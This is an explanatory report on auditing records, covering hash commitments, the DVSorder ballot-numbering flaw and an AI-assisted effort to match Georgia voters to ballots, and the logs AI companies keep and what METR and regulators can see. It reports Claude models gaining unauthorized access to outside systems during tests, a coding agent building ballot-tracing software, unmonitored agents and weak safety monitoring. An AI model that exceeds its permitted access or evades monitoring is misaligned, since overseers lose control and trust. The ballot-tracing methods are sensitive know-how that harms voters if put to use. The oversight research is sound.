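Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) mainly concerned HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a shortened version of the AES encryption method. The company also reported improving attacks on SHA-1 and on Poseidon, another hash function, by less than a factor of ten. It reported no attack on SHA-256, SHA-512 or the newer SHA-3 family. SHA-1 was already unsuitable for commitments because of the 2017 collision.

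The more worrying findings are unpublished. On December 2, the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat." Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that unreleased models had found the weaknesses, which lie in the underlying mathematics. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards.

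Outside experts suspect a weakness in elliptic curves, a family of methods that many digital signatures use. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators to look for certain curves, and inferred that the popular 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought." Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because earlier NSA guidance had already favored the same alternatives. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that one of these curves, P-256, was broken, though cryptographers use "broken" more broadly than most people do. Steven Bellovin also concluded, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), that some curves were no longer strong enough. None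 of these experts suggested a problem with hash functions.

NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers, also offer some indirect reassurance about SHA-256. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the findings do not affect these standards, and NIST (2026) remains confident in them. One of the standards, SLH-DSA, builds its signatures from hash functions, including SHA-256, so a serious general weakness in SHA-256 would probably affect it. But its designers deliberately avoided relying on the difficulty of finding collisions, which are the main danger for commitments. The safety of SLH-DSA therefore doesn't rule out progress on finding collisions.

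If the suspicion about elliptic curves is right, signatures are at greater risk than Merkle trees. The 2013 *Certificate Transparency* standard requires logs to sign their roots with either P-256 or RSA, an older method that the NSA still accepts if the keys are long enough. Someone who could break P-256 might forge a log's signature on a false root, but they could not change a root that a witness had already stored, or make altered records match it. Witnesses should therefore store the roots as well as check the signatures.

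### What remains unproved after a match

Even with a sound hash function and honest witnesses, a match shows only that a record hasn't changed since its maker committed to it. It doesn't show that the record is authentic, meaning that it accurately describes a real event. If Wilkinson County, Georgia, had hashed its faulty cast vote record on election night, that record would still match. A company could likewise invent a transcript of a test that never took place and commit to it promptly. Tying a record to a real event takes other evidence, such as a paper ballot or an independent observer.

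A match also doesn't prove that the records are complete. An auditor who rebuilds a Merkle tree can confirm that they received every record in the commitment, but the tree doesn't include events that were never recorded. Even if Humboldt County had carefully hashed all its ballot images, the 596 ballots in its locked drop box would have had no hashes.

Certificate Transparency partly solves the problem of records that never get logged. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari generally reject a public website's certificate unless it comes with proof that someone submitted it to the logs, so a website owner who wants visitors has a strong reason to make sure the certificate is logged. AI companies have no such incentive, because a model works just as well with logging switched off.

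## How have published ballots revealed how people voted?

Election offices can publish ballots because there are no names on them. But every ballot comes from a particular precinct, and each one cast in person went through a scanner at a particular moment. Other public records can show who was there. In 2026 a researcher with $20 worth of AI tools used such records to match hundreds of Georgia voters to what were probably their ballots.

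### What separates a ballot from its voter

In almost every US state, the public can see the voter file, a list of registered voters that usually gives their addresses and shows whether they voted, but not their choices. *Privacy Violations in Election Results* (Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse, 2023) explains that the voter file and the ballots usually both show the precinct, the method of voting (by mail or in person, for example) and the ballot style, meaning the set of contests that a voter could vote in. These details narrow down who could have cast a particular ballot, though usually only to a group of hundreds.

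The order of voting could link a ballot to one person, because no two voters have the same place in line. Scanners in polling places therefore drop the paper ballots into a bin, where they land out of order, and the software exports the cast vote records in random order, according to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026). If either step fails, someone who knows when a person voted may be able to find that person's ballot. An employer or a violent spouse could then punish the voter for their choices, and a vote buyer could check that the voter had voted as agreed.

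### The DVSorder flaw

In July 2022, researchers at the University of Michigan and Auburn University discovered a flaw in some Dominion scanners, which label each ballot image and cast vote record with an identifying number that is supposed to be random. *DVSorder* (Crimmins, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) showed that the numbers were predictable, so anyone with the published files could put the ballots back in the order people cast them. The researchers found the flaw using only public information, and election officials would have no way of knowing if someone else had done the same. The flaw doesn't allow anyone to change a vote.

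The flaw affected the scanners that voters feed by hand at polling places. Parts of 21 states used them, as did Puerto Rico and parts of Canada, and the researchers found vulnerable files online from 11 states. Dominion's scanners for mailed ballots number the ballots in sequence, which is safe as long as staff shuffle them first.

To identify a ballot, an attacker also needs to know the voter's place in the order, which is often easy to learn. Most polling-place scanners display a running count of ballots. A man who votes right after his wife can read her number and look up her ballot once the county publishes the files. In many states, party observers have a legal right to note who votes. One Georgia county released a day-long video that showed everyone who used a scanner, in order. Some voters announce on social media what number they were at their polling place, without realizing that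 this could reveal their votes.

Computer scientists had been warning about this kind of mistake for almost 20 years. A 2004 study of a Diebold voting machine found that it numbered ballots by a similarly weak method. The Australian Capital Territory's voting system did not shuffle its ballots before officials published them, and when a researcher pointed this out in 2018, the election authority called the problem "purely theoretical." US regulators still repeatedly certified versions of Dominion's software that contained the flaw.

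The Michigan and Auburn researchers told Dominion about the flaw in August 2022 and announced it publicly on October 14, less than a month before the midterm elections. They moved quickly because any ballots that offices released in the meantime would stay traceable forever. They also had no practical way to warn all the affected offices privately, since even the federal agencies had no complete list of them. Lutz (2022), in *The "DVSorder" Dominion Ballot Numbering Vulnerability*, objected that they should not have published exactly how the numbering worked, because officials didn't need the details to avoid the problem. Later events partly support this objection, although the researchers had worked everything out from public files and others could have done the same.

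### San Francisco's scanner logs

Crimmins and colleagues judged that scanner logs like the ones San Francisco publishes pose little privacy risk by themselves. But anyone who has recovered the order of the ballots can use the logs to find when each one was cast, as accurately as the scanner's clock allows. A time-stamped news photograph of a candidate at the scanner might then be enough to identify the candidate's ballot, even years later. Phone location data could be used to identify an ordinary voter's ballot in the same way.

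The researchers checked their ordering of the ballot images against the city's logs, which recorded when a scanner had read a ballot with too many choices marked in a contest. The images they had placed at those points did have too many marks.

On October 10, 2022, the researchers warned California's chief of elections and named San Francisco as an affected city. The state did not pass on the warning. On election day, November 8, San Francisco began posting new files with the flaw, which put the privacy of tens of thousands of voters at risk. The researchers tried to reach the elections department through its website and Twitter but got no reply. The city did not begin to deal with the problem until months later, after the researchers wrote to its Elections Commission.

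Even then, the city deleted the identifying numbers from only one field of the cast vote records for the March 2024 primary. Copies remained in another field and in the names of the image files, so the order was still fully recoverable. Dominion's manual for its corrected software recommended this same incomplete redaction, so the staff may well have thought it was sufficient. An AI company that removes users' names from its logs could easily make the same kind of mistake.

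### An AI-assisted test in Georgia

In August 2026 Max Springer, a Princeton AI researcher who is not a security specialist, reported a test of the flaw on Georgia's May primary. *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* describes how he gave the DVSorder paper to an AI coding agent and asked whether the method would work in Georgia. Within a couple of hours the agent had written working software and listed the other records it would need. It never refused or raised concerns.

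Springer began with two kinds of public file, the counties' lists of early voters and their cast vote records. In 114 of the 139 counties he examined, the agent could recover the order of the in-person ballots, about 1.52 million ballots or 98.9% of those cast in person in these counties.

Recovering the order showed the day each early ballot was cast, though that alone does not identify anyone. Sometimes only one person from a given party and precinct had voted that day with a given type of ballot, so only one ballot could be theirs. Springer could identify about 1% of early in-person voters this way from the public files alone.

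Springer then added scanner logs and check-in records for two places. In Heard County, one of the smallest in Georgia, 650 people had voted early in person. The agent linked more than half of them to a specific ballot and came "within a single swap" for the others, presumably meaning that two voters' ballots might be switched. Springer reports the same result for the 1,860 early voters at Ball Ground, a busy voting site in Cherokee County. Elsewhere he writes that in some counties he can identify every voter's exact ballot, which goes further than these results.

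Ray Lutz, who had criticized the original disclosure, objected in a comment on Springer's post that nobody can confirm the matches. He argued that people don't necessarily scan their ballots in the order they sign in, because some take longer to vote. If one person signs in and leaves without voting, every later match could be off by one. The only way to test a match would be to ask the voter or expose them, and the voter could deny it.

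Lutz is right that Springer did not check the matches against the truth, so the figures for Heard County and Ball Ground are best read as estimates. But some errors would be visible. In a primary, both the check-in record and the ballot show a party, so a list that had slipped by one place would soon pair a Democrat with a Republican ballot. The objection is also weak for the 1% of voters whose ballot was the only one of its kind that day, provided the records are accurate. And an uncertain match can still do harm, because an employer who wants to punish people for their votes may not insist on proof.

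Jeanne Dufort, a voter in Georgia's Morgan County with no technical training, says she also used AI and public records to match voters in one rural county to their ballots in a few hours.

### Georgia's response

Dominion's corrected software received federal certification in March 2023. Groves (2026) reported in *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weakness in system* that Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, put off installing it until after the 2024 presidential election, and that the state still had not installed it as the 2026 midterms approached. In August, State Election Board member Salleigh Grubbs proposed a rule requiring the update by mid-September. A state lawyer replied that the secretary of state had not certified the update, that installation would take months and that the legislature had not funded it. The board rejected the proposal,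 partly because some members doubted they had the authority.

Officials also questioned how much harm the flaw could do. Gabriel Sterling of the secretary of state's office told Brumback that it would be easier to buy or coerce votes using mailed ballots. That may be true of large-scale vote-buying, but someone pressuring a voter over a mailed ballot usually has to be there before the voter sends it. Published records can expose even a voter who went to a polling place to vote in private. Board member Sara Tindall Ghazal, who was frustrated by the delay but voted against the rule, pointed out that revealing how someone voted is a felony. The law may deter people from publishing a list of names, but it is less likely to stop a boss who looks up one employee's vote and never mentions it.

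The state restricted the release of records and hired a vendor to scramble their order, but did not update the scanners. Marilyn Marks, director of the Coalition for Good Governance, thinks this is the wrong approach because insiders and contractors still get the traceable files. She wants the state to stop creating them.

One such contractor is VotingWorks, the audit organization that Marks, Dufort and a third Georgia voter sued in November. Counties send it their cast vote records. According to the Coalition for Good Governance, VotingWorks says it removes a ballot identifier before the files reach its server. The plaintiffs reply that the records often remain traceable. They want the court to stop new deliveries and make VotingWorks secure the copies it has. Research by Crimmins and colleagues supports the plaintiffs' general point. It found that deleting the identifiers is not reliable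 unless the records are also shuffled, because their order can be enough to work out the identifiers. Whether this applies to VotingWorks' files depends on how it and the counties process them.

The plaintiffs do not oppose open records. Dufort regularly analyzes Georgia's election data and wants to compare the ballot images from November with the cast vote records, but she doesn't want her own ballot to be identifiable.

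Penny Brown Reynolds, whom Georgians elected secretary of state in November, will soon have to make the decision about the software. In *Officials must rebuild public confidence in electoral procedures*, one voter, Glover (2026), described learning that a ballot cast in confidence had not been secret. Even if nobody misuses the files, people who doubt that their vote is secret may be less willing to vote.

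### Precincts with only a few voters

Votes can also become public without any flaw in the equipment when a small group votes unanimously. Suppose all ten people who vote in person in a precinct choose the same candidate for president. Anyone with the voter file can find their names and know how each of them voted. If six of the ten voted "yes" on a tax measure and four left it blank, nobody can tell who did which, even from the individual ballots.

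The risk falls quickly as groups get larger. If a fraction *p* of voters supports one of two candidates and the rest support the other, the expected number of people whose vote becomes known in a group of *N* is

*N* × (*p*^*N* + (1 − *p*)^*N*)

If the leading candidate has 70% support, this is about 0.85 people in a group of five, 0.28 in a group of ten and less than 0.01 in a group of 22.

Kuriwaki and colleagues studied Maricopa County, Arizona, where 2,089,563 people voted in November 2020. They counted the voters for whom published ballots would reveal with certainty at least one choice among the roughly 60 contests on the ballot.

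| What the county publishes | Voters with a vote revealed | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for each precinct | 19 | 0.0009% |
| Totals for each precinct and voting method (the county's practice) | 1,088 | 0.05% |
| Every cast vote record | 3,492 | 0.17% |

Publishing every record would therefore have exposed about three times as many people as the county's existing reports, but fewer than one voter in 500. Two groups that cast 0.6% of ballots accounted for 86% of the voters exposed. One group cast provisional ballots, which election staff give to people whose eligibility they need to check. The other cast ballots with only federal contests, because they hadn't provided the proof of citizenship that Arizona requires to vote in state elections. Someone who cast a provisional ballot had about a 27% chance of having a vote revealed, compared with 0.06% for someone who voted by mail.

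The rates would be higher in many primaries, which have fewer voters in each precinct. In Maricopa's 2022 primary, the risk was two to five times as high. The study also doesn't account for the order of voting, so its rates describe a county whose scanners properly randomize the order of ballots. As Lutz pointed out, some of Springer's lone voters would exist even without the DVSorder flaw, but recovering the order probably created many more by separating the ballots by day.

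### Marks that identify a ballot

A voter can also make a ballot identifiable on purpose. Someone who has sold their vote might draw a small star in the margin or write in an agreed name, and the buyer could look for it among the published images. Many states forbid such marks, and officials try to redact them but may miss some. Cast vote records carry less of this risk than images because they leave out stray marks.

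The combination of choices on a ballot can identify the voter. Ten minor contests with three possible answers each (yes, no or blank) allow 59,049 combinations. A vote buyer who cares only about the race for sheriff could assign each seller a different combination for the other contests, then look in the published records for a ballot with that combination and the agreed vote for sheriff. Precinct totals would not show the combinations on individual ballots. Redaction can prevent this only if the office withholds some of the votes that people need for a recount.

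Kuriwaki and colleagues consider voters using published ballots to prove how they voted less serious than publication exposing voters against their will. Buying and selling votes is already a federal crime, and many states let voters photograph their completed ballots, which is an easier way for a dishonest voter to prove their vote. But a photograph may not match the ballot the voter finally casts, whereas a published image shows the ballot the scanner read.

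### Breaking the link before release

The simplest remedy for DVSorder is to remove the identifying numbers and shuffle the records. But without those numbers, auditors can't easily match each image with its cast vote record to check whether the machine read the ballot correctly. Lutz opposed deletion for this reason. An election office can instead give each ballot a new random number and use it for both the image and the record. Crimmins and colleagues released a free program that does this.

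Lutz and the researchers disagree about what the new numbers should look like. The program makes them visibly different from Dominion's, so that staff can see whether a file is safe to release. Lutz would keep the original numbers and swap them among the ballots, so that an attacker could never be sure whether a file was genuine. San Francisco's mistakes are a good argument for visibly different numbers, which help an office work out which of its files are safe.

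David Jefferson, another commenter on Springer's post, suggested sorting the ballots by content instead of shuffling them. Suppose three people vote in three contests, and their ballots, in voting order, are 2-3-1, 1-2-2 and 1-2-1, where each digit is the number of the chosen candidate. The office would publish them as 1-2-1, 1-2-2 and 2-3-1. The list would be the same whatever order people had voted in, so no one could recover that order from it, and anyone could check that the office had sorted the ballots correctly. Unlike shuffling, sorting doesn't require a good source of random numbers, which Dominion's scanners lacked. The office would still have to replace the old identifiers and file names.

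These changes protect the published copies but not the originals. The affected scanners store ballots in voting order on their memory cards, so a dishonest employee or a thief could still trace ballots to voters. Lutz recommended shuffling the paper ballots before scanning them. Voters would put their ballots in identical folders in a box, and poll workers would scan them in a different order. Alternatively, staff could take the ballots in sealed boxes to a central office and scan them there, as San Diego does. This would suit Georgia because its touchscreens don't let people choose too many candidates, so voters don't need a polling-place scanner to catch that mistake. Results would take longer, but no computer would record the voting order.

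Small groups need a different remedy. Germany merges any precinct that has fewer than 50 votes with another precinct. Nevada, New Mexico and Florida withhold some details for groups below a threshold, which ranges from five to 30 votes. In Maricopa County, a threshold of five would have prevented 65% of the exposures. Preventing all of them would have required a threshold of 31, which would also have meant redacting or merging the ballots of more than 11,000 voters who were not at risk.

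The harm to a recount depends on what the office hides. Many Colorado counties remove the votes from the records of small groups, so the public can't count them. It would be better for Maricopa to label provisional ballots as in-person ballots and report federal-only ballots together instead of by precinct, which would keep every vote countable and remove most of the risk. North Carolina adds random numbers to some of its published results and warns that the apparent winner may not be the real one, which defeats the purpose of a recount. An office should apply any of these methods before hashing the files for release, because redaction changes a file's hash.

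### Ballots that are already public

None of this helps voters whose ballots other people have already downloaded. Corrected software protects only future elections, and an election office that deletes a file from its website can't delete the copies. The Coalition for Good Governance wrote that no court can restore the secrecy of a vote once it has been revealed.

Files can also become more revealing after their release. San Francisco had published ballots since 2019, believing they were anonymous. In 2022 a research paper made them traceable, although the files had not changed, and by 2026 AI tools had made the tracing easy enough for almost anyone to do. An office can check a file against every record public today without knowing what another agency will release next year.

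In a dispute over the 2020 ballots of Fulton County, Georgia, a judge ordered the county in late November 2026 to give the State Election Board unredacted copies of its 2020 election records, Groves (2026) reported in *Judge orders Fulton County to give 2020 records to State Election Board*. The FBI had seized the originals in January. The judge limited who may see the copies, but the county appealed at once, arguing that disclosure could violate voters' right to a secret ballot.

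## What logs do AI companies keep, and who can see them now?

Few laws give anyone outside an AI company a right to see its logs. Regulators and the public mostly receive reports that the company wrote, and outsiders who see more have usually been invited by the company. The logs are also much harder to copy and check than a county's ballots, because they come in several kinds, some sets contain hundreds of millions of records, and companies delete some records within weeks.

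### What companies record

| Kind of log | What one entry might contain | A claim an auditor could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and training runs | A document and where it came from, or the time and cause of a restart | The company kept instructions for making pathogens out of the training data |
| Test transcripts | The model's version, the task, every message and action, and the score | The model refused 98% of dangerous requests |
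| User conversations | The account, the time, the user's messages and the model's replies | The chatbot refers users who mention suicide to a crisis line |
| Agents' actions | The tool the agent used, what it entered, the result and who approved it | The agent never deleted files without permission |
| Safety-monitoring alerts | The flagged text or action, the reason for the flag and the reviewer's decision | Staff reviewed every serious alert within a day |
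| Release decisions | The evidence that reviewers considered, their advice and the names of those who approved | The company finished its safety tests before the launch |

A large model learns from trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The nonprofit institute Ai2 is unusual in publishing its training data, and the main set for OLMo 3, a model it released in November 2025, had nearly 6 trillion tokens. An auditor would need the whole set to check that a company had excluded certain material from training, because a sample could easily miss a few documents. The records of a training run are far smaller. In 2022 Meta published a 114-page logbook of the crashes, restarts and changed settings its engineers recorded while training a model called OPT-175B. Developers seldom disclose how long they keep their training data or the records of their training runs.

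Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates how many transcripts a company can keep. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorized access to another organization's real systems. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given it internet access.

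Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for the search, which missed some transcripts. Staff found the missing transcripts in August, while assembling others to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training exercises and from agents working under other agents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

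Reading 481 million transcripts at one a minute would take a person about 4,000 years of full-time work, so an auditor would have to rely on software too. The missing set is a more serious problem, because Anthropic wanted to find every relevant transcript and still overlooked some, as Latah County overlooked 2,342 ballots. An auditor who had asked for "all" the transcripts in July would have received an incomplete set from a company that believed it was complete. Encouragingly, the omission came to light because staff were preparing copies for an outsider.

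User conversations are even more numerous. ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025). Retention periods depend on the product and the user's settings. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would keep consumers' conversations for up to five years if they allowed training on them, and would otherwise continue its 30-day retention policy. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, although courts have ordered it to keep some chats longer and hand some over. An auditor who visited once a year would find many conversations gone. The company could keep hashes of those conversations indefinitely, but the auditor would need the original text to check them.

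An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one task, so its log grows quickly. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, the program stores a record of each session on the user's own computer, for 30 days by default. A business can also have the program send its systems a report of each action, including the tool used, whether the action succeeded and how long it took. These reports leave out the text of prompts unless the business chooses to include it. They could still help an auditor, because the customer has a copy that the AI company doesn't control.

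Some safety alerts come from customers' conversations and others from the company's own use of its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes automated reviews of past internal activity and controls that block actions as they happen. When a customer's conversation breaks the rules, the company's 2025 privacy terms let it keep the text for up to two years and the score from its detection software for up to seven. In the last five of those seven years, an auditor could count the alerts but could not read the conversations behind them. A recount with cast vote records but no ballot images would have the same problem.

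A low number of alerts is reassuring only if the monitoring was running. Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* also lists a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources were not monitored. The alert log would not show any dangers that the company missed in those cases.

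Records of release decisions are the smallest set, perhaps a few dozen documents a year. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and on its safeguards, then advises the executives who decide. Hashes handed over before launch could confirm that those reports existed by then, but an auditor would still have to judge whether the decision was sensible.

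### The EU's rules on logs

The EU AI Act comes closest to giving outsiders a right to logs. Article 12 requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to record events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the organization using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 21 lets a national regulator obtain the provider's logs by making a reasoned request, but the public has no such right.

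These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on July 27 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028, to systems built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). A grace period also exempts many systems already on the market by then, unless their makers change the design significantly.

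Article 12 of the EU AI Act gives a specific list of what to record only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. They must log when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the log has to cover events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system, which leaves providers a lot of freedom. Two companies selling similar hiring software could keep very different logs and both comply, and a regulator might be able to use only one of those logs to reconstruct how the software handled a rejected application.

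Most of the logs discussed so far fall outside these articles, because a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude is not a high-risk system by itself. Separate rules require the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, document the tests and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for this documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These powers became available in August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role.

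A test transcript would probably count as "additional information," but until someone asked, the company would choose what to keep. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice promised to keep documentation about each model for ten years after its release. Much of that documentation describes things such as where the training data came from and how testers measured a risk, so it is closer to an official's account of a vote count than to the ballots.

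### Reports and audits under US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. A company that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. This preserves evidence for a later investigation, but the act does not automatically give the public or independent auditors the underlying logs.

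New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires companies to publish frameworks and report critical incidents. They have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have been more useful to auditors because it required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments replaced most of that version with language modeled on California's law and seem to have removed the requirement.

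Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Much of the law follows California's and New York's, but only Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). This requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Penalties under the law are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

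The auditor could see logs under this law. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary to complete the audit," including unredacted versions of what it has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The developer can impose security and confidentiality rules on the auditor. If a company's framework promised a certain test before every release, the auditor would have a good case for seeing the transcripts of that test. The company might reply that a summary was enough, and the phrase "reasonably necessary" would allow that argument.

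Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit covers the developer's obligations under the act and the developer's internal controls for meeting them. DLA Piper (2026) and Wilson Sonsini describe a narrower audit of compliance with the rules on safety frameworks. Under the narrower scope, an auditor might confirm that a company followed its framework without checking whether it had reported every incident.

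Either way, outsiders would mostly see the auditor's conclusions. The auditor has to report whether the developer complied and make recommendations, according to DLA Piper, and the legislature's summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* mentions rules for keeping and publishing the results. The auditor also judges a company against promises it wrote itself, so a developer with a vague framework would pass more easily than one that had committed to specific tests and thresholds.

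### What METR saw in October 2026

Companies have given METR more access than any of these laws currently gives an independent evaluator. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its sabotage risk report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a later review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version of the risk report with five passages that were not public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger from AI agents that the companies used internally.

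This access has already exposed at least one counting error. To support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, Anthropic had surveyed people about how they used its model. In May, METR (2026) reported that the company's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative. A reader with only the summary would have had little chance of noticing this. METR had larger objections to the survey, including its small sample and the way it framed the questions, but other evidence led it to agree that the risk was very low.

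The October 20, 2026, review covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to the safeguards or alignment training. They also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

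METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. It included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made the reviewers think that monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for including evidence that made its safeguards look worse. But Anthropic had chosen the examples, and the reviewers could not tell from the report whether these were the worst failures, typical ones or the only ones that staff had found. To find out, the reviewers would have needed the monitoring records, or at least a sample they had drawn themselves.

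Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's prepublication review. Anthropic had given one of its own models, Mythos 5, access to more material than it gave them. The model had access to internal Slack channels, documents and the company's code when it reviewed the risk report, according to The Next Web.

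### An evaluator inside the company

METR's reviewers had agreed to those terms before Anthropic announced a more generous arrangement. On October 15, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access." It had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools.

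The first results came out on November 5. METR's staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no money, whereas Georgia had paid the company that recounted its ballot images.

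This time the evaluators saw much more, but their readers still could not see most of the important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other researchers might well have preferred a different interpretation, but they could not examine the data.

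Whether anyone else can check the evidence matters most when the evaluator and the company disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on November 5, METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed a threshold meant to serve as the company's early warning.

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. That is a good reason to show certain logs only to an evaluator, but the public must then trust the evaluator instead of the company. The evaluator also can't confirm that the records are intact through employee-like access alone.

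### Proposed levels of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels," based on how confident an auditor could be in the conclusions. Miles Brundage previously advised OpenAI on policy and now runs a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

A first-level audit typically lasts a few weeks and focuses on one system. The auditors can test several versions of the model and see limited internal information. A second-level audit takes at least months and examines the company's practices more broadly. Its auditors receive samples of training and testing logs, parts of the training data, and records of the company's computing use and decisions. They can also interview staff, read unredacted safety arguments and test the model with its safeguards removed. Brundage and colleagues see this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.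 At the highest level, verification would be continuous, and the company would find it hard to deceive the auditors.

METR's October 20 review relied only on a document, which is less access than the first level. The eleven-week assessment was closer to the second level because it drew on interviews and data on computing power, but it addressed a narrower question than a full audit would.

The first explicit mention of logs is at the second level, which calls for samples. Their value depends on who picks them. If an Anthropic employee had chosen the sample from the transcripts the company knew about in July, the sample could not have included the fourth break-in. To choose a sample, an auditor would need a list of all the tests and some reason to believe the list was complete.

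In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, worries that talk of verification and auditing is premature. Cotra argues that companies don't yet make standardized safety claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may show only that the model learned to do well on that test. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence about risk so that safety standards don't depend on opaque judgments.

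This objection is strongest against broad conclusions, such as METR's judgment that the risk of catastrophe was low. It matters less for narrow claims, such as a refusal rate or the date of a test, which an auditor could check against a complete set of logs.

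## What ties a record to the event it describes?

A log can be complete and unaltered and still be wrong about what happened. When a ballot image is in doubt, election officials can check the paper ballot. AI logs rarely have an equivalent, so auditors would need evidence from outside the log. Researchers have proposed several kinds, but most have worked only partially, only on small models, or only in theory.

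### Altered ballot images

A voter who fills in a ballot by hand can see what is on it, and no software can change the ink afterward. Machines later produce the ballot image and the cast vote record. If a scanner's software is faulty or malicious, both records may be wrong in the same way.

In *UnclearBallot* (2019), Bernhard, Kandula and colleagues showed that software could alter ballot images convincingly. They took scans of 181,541 real ballots from the November 2018 election in Clackamas County, Oregon, and had a program try to change each voter's choice on one ballot measure. The program skipped any ballot on which the change might be noticeable and altered 62,400 images, or 34%. Two of the researchers inspected 1,000 of the altered images at random and found no visible sign of tampering. The measure had passed by a margin of 5%, so an attacker could have reversed the apparent result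 by altering far fewer images. The program needed about 0.28 seconds per ballot, fast enough to keep up with a high-speed scanner.

To do this in a real election, an attacker would have to get the program onto the county's equipment and change the official count to match. If one scanner produces both the images and the cast vote records, infecting that scanner could be enough. In Humboldt County, where volunteers scan the ballots again on their own equipment, the attacker would have to corrupt both systems so that their results match. But people who download the volunteers' images still depend on the second scan because, as Cordero and colleagues write, "the digitized images must be trusted."

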